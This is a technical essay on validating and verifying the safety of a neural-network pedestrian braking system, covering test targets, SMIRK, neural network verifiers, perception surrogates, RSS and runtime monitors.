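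The third principle is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a radar costs $200 per car and cuts the rate of pedestrian collisions from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, the radar would prevent 2.7 collisions a year for $200,000, and leaving it out would be hard to justify. Another device at the same price that cut the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 9 × 10⁻⁸ would prevent one collision every 33 years. ALARP doesn't set a target rate, so the engineers have to decide which measures are worth having and then test for the rate they expect with those measures in place.

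The test becomes much shorter if engineers can count a dangerous behaviour that is more common than the harm it causes. For example, the criterion for braking without cause might be 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. If another vehicle is close behind 10 per cent of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10 per cent of those cases, and 10 per cent of the resulting collisions injure somebody, then one in 1,000 needless braking events causes an injury. The car may therefore brake needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours, and the validation target is 30,000 hours without such an event. A test fleet of 50 cars could drive that in a month.

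This shortcut depends on the three percentages holding when the car brakes for no reason. For example, low sun may make the network mistake a shadow for a person and also dazzle the driver behind. If half of those drivers fail to stop, the target rises to 150,000 hours. The shortcut saves little for missed pedestrians in any case. If half of them jump clear, as in the event tree, the target falls only from 30 million hours to 15 million.

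Engineers can also set a target as a number of scenarios. Suppose they allow a total of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, with low sun causing a tenth of them. If there are 0.002 low-sun encounters per hour and half the people the network misses jump clear, the network can miss at most one person in 100,000 such encounters. To support that rate, the engineers need 300,000 encounters without a miss. At the miss rate assumed in the event tree, one in 1,000, the network would miss about 300 people in that test, so the engineers would do better to exclude low sun or add a radar before running the test.

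### SMIRK and the known scenarios

SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that Borg and colleagues built in simulation, is a rare case in which outsiders can inspect all of this work. Its radar first checks for any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Finally, an anomaly detector, which is a second network, compresses the part of the image around the detected object and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object doesn't resemble the training data, so SMIRK does not brake for it. This check is meant to prevent the car from braking for things that aren't people.

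The team generated 4,928 simulated runs with eight human figures, and 100 runs with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They trained the network on three of the figures and kept three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who hadn't worked on the network ran this verification on 208,884 images.

Without the anomaly detector, the network produced false detections in 0.21 per cent of the images within 80 metres, more than the 0.1 per cent that the requirements allowed. The detector reduced this to 0.015 per cent. But it also raised the share of images within 50 metres in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent, which was still below the limit of 7 per cent.

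The anomaly detector reduced needless braking but made SMIRK miss more pedestrians. Over all distances, it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. SMIRK missed him in 0.08 per cent of his images without the detector and in 3.8 per cent with it. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the detector may have been doing what the team built it to do, which was to reject inputs unlike its training data.

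SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it, so these misses can come in long runs. One requirement was meant to limit such runs by allowing SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one of five successive images in at most 1 per cent of sequences. However, the table of results uses a limit of 3 per cent. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK's result was 2.3 per cent, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement's.

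To test the complete system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions that included a pedestrian to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, so earlier detection wasn't possible. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

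These results are strong, but SMIRK's operational design domain is very narrow. It covers a rural road with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. That excludes low sun, wheelchairs and parked vans. The verification includes "occluded" pedestrians, but these are people partly outside the image, not behind an object. The network detected 84 per cent of them, or 78 per cent with the anomaly detector.

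Simulation of this kind is also poorly suited to step 6. Borg and colleagues note that nothing appears in their scenes unless they put it there, and that the only natural variation was clouds moving across the sky. Engineers using such a simulation would not discover a problem with a yellow raincoat unless they had thought to include one.

### Generating scenarios nobody wrote

One way around this is to have a program generate the scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses two language models running on a laptop to generate test scenarios for a simulated robot, which has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room without hitting obstacles.

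One model reads a description of the room, the robot and its safety requirements, and writes four layouts at a time. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times, or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for layouts unlike the recent ones.

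Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the layouts from the language models. The written descriptions also helped the team group failures by cause. Several bad layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and in one the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time in 15 of its 50 runs. Other layouts forced the robot to reverse, which exposed its lack of a rear sensor. In SOTIF terms, the program moved these scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2.

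Some of the extra failures found with the language models may come from more crowded rooms, which weakens the evidence that the models design better tests. Their layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators picked any number in a range. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer baseline. The language models also covered less of the space of possible layouts, so the team recommends them as a supplement to random generation.

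A similar program might help the braking car's engineers, since a language model can easily suggest scenes such as a child on a mobility scooter or two men carrying a mannequin. But producing a camera image that misleads a network in the way the real street would is much harder than rearranging blocks in a room. Like the searches on the truck's planning software, the program would also give the engineers problems to fix but no estimate of how many remain.

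### When to stop

However long engineers search, Area 3 will never be empty, so they need a way to judge how much of it is left.

In the blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposed tracking how often surprises occur. A surprise is a gap in the requirements or something in the outside world that the engineers didn't know about. An ordinary software bug doesn't count, because the engineers knew what the software should do and got it wrong. Somebody therefore has to examine each incident, including near misses and harmless odd behaviour. If surprises turn up every hour in testing, they will probably turn up about as often after release, but they are unlikely to start arriving hourly if none has turned up in hundreds of thousands of hours of testing. Koopman adds that the car should have a good record of noticing when something is wrong and responding safely, since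 some surprises will always get through.

A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses such records to estimate the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new type. If engineers have sorted 2,000 unusual events recorded by the test fleet into types, and 40 of the events are the only ones of their type, the Good–Turing estimate is 40/2,000, or 2 per cent.

An event picked at random from the 2,000 has a 2 per cent chance of being one of the 40 whose type occurred only once. Such an event, and no other, would have been of a new type if it had come after the other 1,999. If the next event comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being a new type should also be about 2 per cent. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many types exist.

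The engineers have to keep recording occurrences of a type after they have fixed it. If they log only failures and every fix works, each type will appear only once and the estimate will be useless. They also have to decide what counts as a type. A team that files yellow raincoats and yellow jackets separately will get a higher estimate than one that files both under "bright clothing".

Two per cent is a share of events, and the risk also depends on how often events occur and how often they cause harm. If the 2,000 events came from 100,000 hours of driving, one occurred every 50 hours on average, and an event of a new type would occur about once every 2,500 hours. If one in 100 of these new events led to a collision with a pedestrian, the collision rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is 40 times the target of 10⁻⁷, even if the engineers had perfectly fixed every problem they had seen.

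To meet the target, new types would have to arrive no more than once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, the engineers could support that rate with 300,000 hours in which no new type appeared, a hundredth of the 30 million hours they would need if they counted collisions. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that one new type in 100 does harm. The Good–Turing estimate can't support that assumption, because it doesn't indicate how severe an unseen event will be, and severe events may well be over-represented among the rarest. It also doesn't distinguish one undiscovered type that accounts for the full 2 per cent from a heavy tail of thousands of very rare types. One fix would remove the single type, but years of fixes might make little difference to the heavy tail.

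The estimate also applies only to the roads and season in which the fleet recorded its events. If the cars move to a city with trams, the chance that the next event is of a new type may be far above 2 per cent on the first day. Engineers can start a separate count for each new city and release the car there only once new types have become rare. They should keep counting after release, because a rise in new types may mean an update has made the car worse or the streets have changed.

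## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Testing and searching check examples, one hour or one scenario at a time, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives the general form of the claim. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, engineers prove that whenever x is in X, f(x) is in Y. For the braking network, X might contain every image of a person 16 metres ahead, and Y every reported distance between 15 and 16 metres. Programs called verifiers can now check many claims of this form. Defining X is harder, because somebody has to say which images show a person.

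### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and this output:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The output is just the distance between x and 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.5. A verifier can try to prove this by bound propagation, which means calculating a range for each neuron in turn from the ranges of its inputs:

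1. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. 0.5 − x also lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 1.

This is true but too weak, because y could reach 1 only if both neurons output 0.5, which requires x to be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The intervals don't capture that both neurons receive the same x.

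Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so y is again at most 0.5. The two halves cover every possible x, which completes the proof.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they are too loose, it splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part, which it may split again. The search ends when the verifier has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one of them. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y is at most 0.4, x = 0 would have been a counterexample, because y is 0.5 there.

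A verifier is sound if it confirms only properties that hold, and complete if it confirms every property that holds. Interval bounds are sound, since y really is at most 1, but incomplete, since they can't prove that y is at most 0.5. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that branch and bound can restore completeness. In practice it may run out of time, so a verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

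### Tighter bounds or more splits

The best verifiers replace intervals with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input. When a ReLU's input z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its output is never above the line 0.5(z + 0.5). In the small network, this makes the first neuron's output at most 0.5x and the second's at most 0.5 − 0.5x. The x terms cancel, and the verifier proves that y is at most 0.5 without splitting anything.

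Linear bounds are still inexact. At x = 0.5 the first neuron outputs 0, but its upper bound there is 0.25. In a deep network, such gaps carry over into later layers and may grow until the final bound is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then has to split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately.

A verifier can split the input set, as above, or it can split on a neuron, treating the cases where that neuron's input is positive or negative separately. Splitting the input set works well when the network has only a few inputs. With a 32 by 32 greyscale image, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^1,024, or about 10^308, parts. Verifiers therefore usually split on neurons when the input is an image. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of positive and negative neuron inputs, but good bounds rule out most of them early.

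*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the extra computing time that tighter bounds need for a simulated car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle. For each of ten small sets of starting states, the team calculated a range for the car's safety margin. Interval bounds took 0.13 seconds per set and gave ranges averaging 1.96 metres wide. Linear bounds took 1.85 seconds and gave 0.62 metres, and a more careful version of them took 98 seconds and gave 0.23 metres. Since a full proof needs thousands of such calculations, the team chose the 1.85-second method.

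### Aircraft collision avoidance

The field's standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as a strong left turn.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs, and splits on a neuron only when necessary. One of the ten properties is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

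The ten properties give 186 checks, because four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each. Some of the original checks never finished, and the rest took from seconds to days. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that by 2025 three verifiers could each complete all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47.

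ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and distances.

### What verifiers could solve in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −150. The organisers then scale the scores so that every group of problems counts equally.

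The seven verifiers ranked in 2025 faced 16 groups of problems in the regular track and nine in an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). Its results on six of the groups show where the difficulty lies:

| Network's task | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
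| Generate an image of a vehicle and estimate its distance | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classify photographs with a small vision transformer | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95 per cent. All 124 unsolved problems were about classifying images. The sentence classifiers, which are tiny networks, make up 40 per cent of the problems and raise the overall figure considerably. The three photograph groups exclude problems that a simple method could prove, so their unsolved shares overstate how often verifiers fail on ordinary photographs.

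A verifier can do better on a large network than on a small one. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those problems let only a single pixel vary. It failed on more than a third of the problems about vision transformers with about 70,000 weights. Transformers use attention, an operation that is harder to bound than a ReLU.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In 2025, one group of 50 problems had hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was almost certainly wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA reported 18. The main ranking gave points for these false proofs. Only an alternative ranking, which allowed for tiny rounding errors when checking counterexamples, penalised them.

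A similar conflict arose over the CIFAR-100 photographs. The verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. At least 19 of NNV's proofs therefore conflict with a counterexample. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the verifier still earns its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise a rival's proof.

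The 2026 competition ranked 13 verifiers, and α,β-CROWN won again. The organisers also introduced a more precise specification language, which can express properties that involve several networks. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Engineers making a safety case would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

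### From one image to a braking car

A proof about the network alone does not establish how the car will behave. The car can still stop in time even if the network misses a pedestrian in many images. Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on a loop in which the camera produces an image, the network estimates a distance, the brakes slow the car, and the camera takes the next image from a new position.

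Engineers have equations for every part of this loop except the camera. They model the camera with a perception surrogate, usually another neural network, which generates the images the camera might deliver when the car is in a given state. The verifier can then treat the surrogate, the perception network and the car's motion as one calculation. Its inputs are the car's distance and speed instead of thousands of pixels, plus a few numbers called latents that account for differences between images taken at the same distance.

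Two kinds of surrogate are common. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and the generator's latents are random noise. A world model learns to predict what a sensor would observe in a given state, and its designers can choose what the latents represent.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this approach to emergency braking. In their benchmark, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, a network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second network uses the estimate and the true speed to choose a braking command u between 0 and 1. The distance d and speed v then change as follows:

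- d becomes d − 0.05v
- v becomes v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car is safe if it stops within 11.9 seconds without d reaching 0. The team divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s, and tried to determine separately whether each cell was safe.

Suppose a cell contains distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 14.1 to 14.4 m/s. The verifier bounds all the images that the surrogate can generate for these states, then the resulting distance estimates, then the resulting braking commands. If the commands lie between 0.4 and 0.8, the speed after one step lies between about 13.76 and 14.17 m/s. The width of the speed range has grown from 0.3 to 0.41 m/s in a twentieth of a second. Over as many as 238 steps, such growth can make a safe cell look as if it might lead to a collision.

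The procedure therefore applies several methods to each cell, starting with the cheapest:

1. It simulates thousands of random starting states and latents. If any run ends in a collision, the cell is falsified.
2. It propagates bounds forward from the cell, one step at a time.
3. It tightens the bounds and splits the cell into smaller ones.
4. It analyses several steps together, so that it doesn't lose the connections between them.
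5. It works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one, and checks that the car can't be in any of them.

### Resolved is not the same as safe

The greyscale version of the benchmark uses a GAN that Feiyang Cai and colleagues released in 2025 with their own verifier. The colour version uses a new world model.

| Version | Verifier | Proved safe | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
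|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, GAN | Cai's team | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, GAN | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The earlier verifier left almost 39 per cent of the greyscale cells unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of them. A cell counts as resolved if it is either proved safe or falsified. The share proved safe is 65 per cent for greyscale and 47 per cent for colour. The procedure resolved 82 per cent of the colour cells and had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825, so the share proved safe may rise. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

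Many of these verdicts depend little on the perception network. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Roughly 3,300 cells contain a state from which no amount of braking would prevent a collision, so the procedure would have falsified them even with perfect perception. The simulated car also slows at 2.53 m/s² without any braking command, which is enough to stop it in time in roughly 3,800 cells, whatever the network outputs.

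That leaves about 2,900 cells in which the network makes a difference. In greyscale, the new procedure proved about 2,750 of them safe and falsified about 150, which is a strong result. The earlier verifier proved 2,669 cells safe, fewer than the number that are safe without braking, so it may not have proved any of these 2,900. In the colour version, the proofs may cover as few as 900 of them.

The colour result also required a change to the car's perception network. The original benchmark's network uses attention, and the team replaced it with a convolutional network, which is easier to verify. In a comparison of three perception networks on the same task, the procedure proved 120 cells safe in about 10 GPU-hours with the convolutional network, but only 10 with the original-sized attention network. The attention network was more accurate, however, with an average distance error of 0.17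 metres, compared with 0.38 for the convolutional network. Engineers who insist on a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

Getting the proof also means accepting low-resolution images. If the braking car's camera had a 90-degree view and 32 by 32 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide would be half a pixel wide at 16 metres. A useful camera would need far more pixels, and processing them would probably take a larger network.

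Proofs have one practical advantage over road tests, since engineers can repeat a proof quickly after retraining the network. With 100 GPUs, the greyscale calculation would take about ten hours, compared with ten years for the fleet's road test.

### A surrogate with no variation

Geng and colleagues instead removed the latents. They argue that a GAN's noise has no physical meaning, so engineers have to allow a wide range of values for it. The verifier must then cover many images that no camera would produce, which loosens its bounds. Their deterministic world model generates exactly one image for each state.

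They also trained the model to be most accurate in the parts of an image that most affect the car controller's command. To find those parts, they covered each patch of an image in turn and measured how much the command changed. During training, they gave errors in the influential patches more weight and penalised the model whenever its image led to a different command from the original image.

On the braking benchmark, the average error in the braking command was 0.025, compared with 0.123 for a GAN, and the range for the safety margin was almost four times narrower. But when the whole loop was run, the car's path still differed from its path with the original camera images by 4.5 per cent of the range of possible states, not much better than the GAN's 5.3 per cent. The proofs also covered a much smaller set of starting states, with distances of 6 to 8 metres and speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s.

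Removing the latents makes the proof easier partly because it removes the difficulty the proof should address. The deterministic model generates the same picture of a woman 16 metres ahead at noon and in low sun, so a proof based on it can't cover glare unless the engineers build a separate model for each kind of light.

Training the model to match the controller also has a drawback. Geng and colleagues found that if this objective has too much weight, the model fits the controller rather than the camera. After retraining the braking network, engineers would have to check whether the model still reproduces what the new network responds to. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this problem by training their world model on images alone.

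### Nobody can define a person in pixels

Verification requires a specification. The usual one for image networks is local robustness, which does not require engineers to define what a person, for example, looks like. They take one image that a human has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit. Luo and Liu note that correctness is easier to define for classification than for networks that output positions, where engineers also have to decide how large an error is acceptable.

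In the vision transformer problems, each of 3,072 colour values could change by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A single proof covers roughly 10^1,465 images, more than any amount of testing could cover, but they all look the same to a human. Low sun can change a pixel by 100 steps or more, and a yellow raincoat changes hundreds of pixels together. Local robustness also doesn't help with an image that the network already gets wrong, since the network may miss the woman in every nearby image too.

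A perception surrogate lets engineers write the property in one line, because they only need to require that the car's distance to an obstacle never reach zero. However, they still need to say which images show an obstacle at a given distance, and they do so by accepting whatever the surrogate generates. If the surrogate's training images contained no wheelchair users, the proof does not cover them, and the verifier will not report the gap.

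The specification problem therefore remains, but as a question about the surrogate's training data. Engineers who prove properties of a planner or a simple monitor largely avoid the problem, because its inputs are distances and speeds.

### How faithful the surrogate has to be

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the surrogate, and that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera. They trained and tested their world models on images from a driving simulator, so the guarantees don't cover differences between the surrogate and the simulator, or between the simulator and real streets.

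They measured the first gap on simulated images held out of training. The colour world model's typical error was 0.118 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of the 255 steps. The GAN previously used for colour images had an error of 0.191, despite having 130 times as many weights. But engineers can't close the gap just by allowing every pixel to be off by 30 steps, because the best verifier failed on more than a third of the transformer problems when pixels could be off by only one step.

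The greyscale result leaves no cells unresolved, but its images match the simulator less well than the colour version's. On a measure of how well an image preserves the structure of the scene, where 1 is a perfect match, the greyscale GAN scored 0.45 and the colour world model scored 0.82. Cai's team did not publish the GAN's training images, so it is unclear how fair this comparison is.

The proof may only need the network's distance estimate for each camera image to fall within the range that the verifier calculated for that state, rather than a match for every pixel. Engineers could check this on real images with known distances. By the 3/p rule, they would need three million independent images with no exceptions to show that fewer than one in a million falls outside the range. The proof would then rest on a statistical claim about the camera.

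Rounding leaves a smaller gap. The team computed its bounds with ordinary computer arithmetic and doesn't claim that they remain sound despite rounding errors.

### What a meaningful latent can offer

The best reply to these objections is that if a surrogate's latents have physical meaning, engineers at least know which conditions the proof is meant to cover. The greyscale GAN has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can say whether that range includes rain, dusk or a dirty lens. The colour world model has a single latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. Engineers can compare this range with the operational design domain and see that the proof covers low sun but not rain or fog.

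They can also see that the latents include the sun's altitude but not its direction relative to the car, and glare depends on both. The proof may therefore guarantee little about a car driving straight into the sun, even though it covers every altitude.

Meaningful latents also let engineers use what they learn on the road. After discovering the problem with yellow raincoats, they could add clothing colour as a latent and try to prove that the car stops for a pedestrian dressed in any colour. This would be a much stronger result than retesting with yellow alone. However, each new latent would make the proof require more computation, and some conditions don't reduce to a number on a scale, such as the different shape of a pedestrian in a wheelchair or a scene in which two men carry a mannequin.

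## Enclosing the learned component in parts that can be proved

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and prove properties of the conventional parts around it, so that less depends on the network being right. In the braking car, these parts are the rule for when to brake, the code that applies the rule, and any separate check that can override the network. They all work with distances and speeds instead of pixels.

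### The safe distance in RSS

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), with which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made precise their idea of never causing an accident. Its basic formula gives the distance a car must keep from whatever is ahead of it:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a the most it might accelerate before it reacts, and b the least it will brake afterwards. The vehicle ahead travels at speed u and brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

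Suppose the braking car travels at 14 m/s, reacts within 0.5 seconds, might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 6 m/s². For a person standing in its path, the terms are:

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Travel at the current speed before the car reacts | 14 × 0.5 = 7 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if the car is still accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m |
| (v + aρ)²/2b | Braking from the resulting 15 m/s | 15²/12 = 18.75 m |
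| u²/2B | Travel of the vehicle ahead while it brakes (subtracted) | 0 m |

The total is 26 metres, nearly 10 metres more than the bare stopping distance of 16.3 metres. On a wet road where the car could only brake at 4 m/s², it would be 35 metres. RSS also allows 50 centimetres for the pedestrian's movement, in case she sets off at 2 m/s² and takes half a second to react before slowing at the same rate. For someone running at 10 km/h, the same values give about 5 metres, although the paper gives 15.

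The last term shortens the safe distance when the car ahead is moving. If that car is travelling at 14 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 13.75 metres. It would be the full 26 metres if the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values, because a higher B makes the assumption safer but the driving more cautious.

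When the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes the safe gap long enough for this response, so a car that starts from a safe gap can't hit the vehicle ahead. The car ends each episode either stationary or with a safe gap, so the same argument applies to the next one. It calculates a limit for each road user separately and obeys the strictest, so it never has to analyse all their possible movements together.

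### Blame and collisions

The rule guarantees that the car won't be to blame for a collision, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The car reacts within ρ and can brake at b on the road surface it is on.
- Vehicles ahead don't brake harder than B, and pedestrians stay within set limits on acceleration and changes of direction.
- Nobody emerges from a hidden place faster than a set speed.
- The car perceives every visible road user correctly.

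*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) points out that RSS assumes perception has no performance limitations. For the braking car, most of the danger comes from such limitations.

Even if all the assumptions about the car itself hold, it may still hit somebody. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps out 20 metres ahead. The car was entitled to expect her to wait, so it isn't responsible under RSS. It must still brake, but if it holds its speed for the half-second before it reacts, it hits her at 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules, which is a much stronger condition than one car driving carefully.

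They also describe a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance, the one in front swerves at the last moment, and the follower hits a stationary vehicle it couldn't see. RSS formalises one interpretation of the legal duty of care, and a court could judge such a case differently.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Some part of the car has to enforce the rule. In a common arrangement, a complex part called the doer drives, a simpler checker monitors it, and a fallback takes over when the checker finds a violation. Engineers try to prove that the checker and the fallback keep the car safe whatever the doer does.

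The checker is a runtime monitor that needs the distance and speed of anything in the car's path, the doer's current command, and the car's maximum braking rate. It needs this information early enough for the car to stop. If the checker and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car travels 7 metres before it slows, so the checker has to detect a standing person at least 23.3 metres away.

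Fu and colleagues give an early example of a proved fallback. Their design has a main driving channel and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors. After a fault, the car can drive to a repair shop, pull over comfortably, stop quickly using the safety channel, or brake blindly. The team modelled the switching logic and proved that it meets five requirements, including that exactly one non-faulty component is always in control. The final model had more than a billion states.

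The proof process found an error that road testing would probably have missed. An earlier version met all the requirements when the network buffer could hold one or two messages. When it could hold three, the verification tool ran for more than ten days and found a deadlock, in which diagnostic messages filled the network and blocked the command to change mode.

However, the model assumes that the car always detects faults and is safe as soon as it begins a quick or emergency stop. The design includes ways to detect missed objects, such as comparing the main channel with the safety channel, but the proof assumes they work. If nothing detects that the network has missed the woman in the glare, the proved switching logic never starts.

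### Monitoring the network's output

A monitor without its own sensor can still check the network's outputs for suspicious patterns. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) define a silent failure as a confident wrong output that raises no error. In their framework, FAME, engineers write a requirement in a logic for signals that change over time, and a program turns the requirement into a monitor. Their test requirement was that the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images.

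The test covered 200 simulated scenarios. In the 100 ordinary ones, the monitor raised no false alarms. In the other 100, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network violated the requirement 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 94 per cent. Because there were only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 99 per cent. The figures count detections, not collisions that a fallback prevented.

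In one scenario, the car turned into low sun and the network missed a pedestrian in 12 successive images. The monitor detected the failure because the network had already been tracking her and her track disappeared without her leaving the area. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb into the glare is a harder case, because if the network has never reported her, the monitor has no track that could disappear.

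In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule that the network must never label a pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can check that rule in a simulator, which records what each object really is, but a monitor on the road would need another way to recognise people.

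*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) combines a monitor of the system's function with an anomaly monitor. An anomaly monitor may react to inputs unlike the training data even when no written rule covers them. But how unfamiliar an input is doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, as SMIRK's rejection of the construction worker showed.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

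The miss rates of a network and a separate monitor can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. In that case, if each misses one person in 1,000, both should miss the same person once in a million encounters.

Suppose the engineers add a second network that reads the same camera and can trigger the brakes by itself. Each network misses one person in a million in ordinary light and one in 1,000 in low sun, which accounts for 2 per cent of encounters. The overall miss rate of each is therefore 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. As in the event tree, there is one encounter every ten hours, and half the people that the car misses jump clear:

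| How the engineers combine the rates | Both miss, per encounter | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two overall rates | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Multiply separately for each kind of light | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Assume that glare hides half the people the first network misses in low sun from the second as well | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the last row is true, engineers who multiply the overall rates will conclude that the car is about 4,500 times better than the target of 10⁻⁷, when it is five times worse. Even if the networks shared no weakness within each kind of light, this estimate would be 45 times too low, because both networks do badly at the same time of day.

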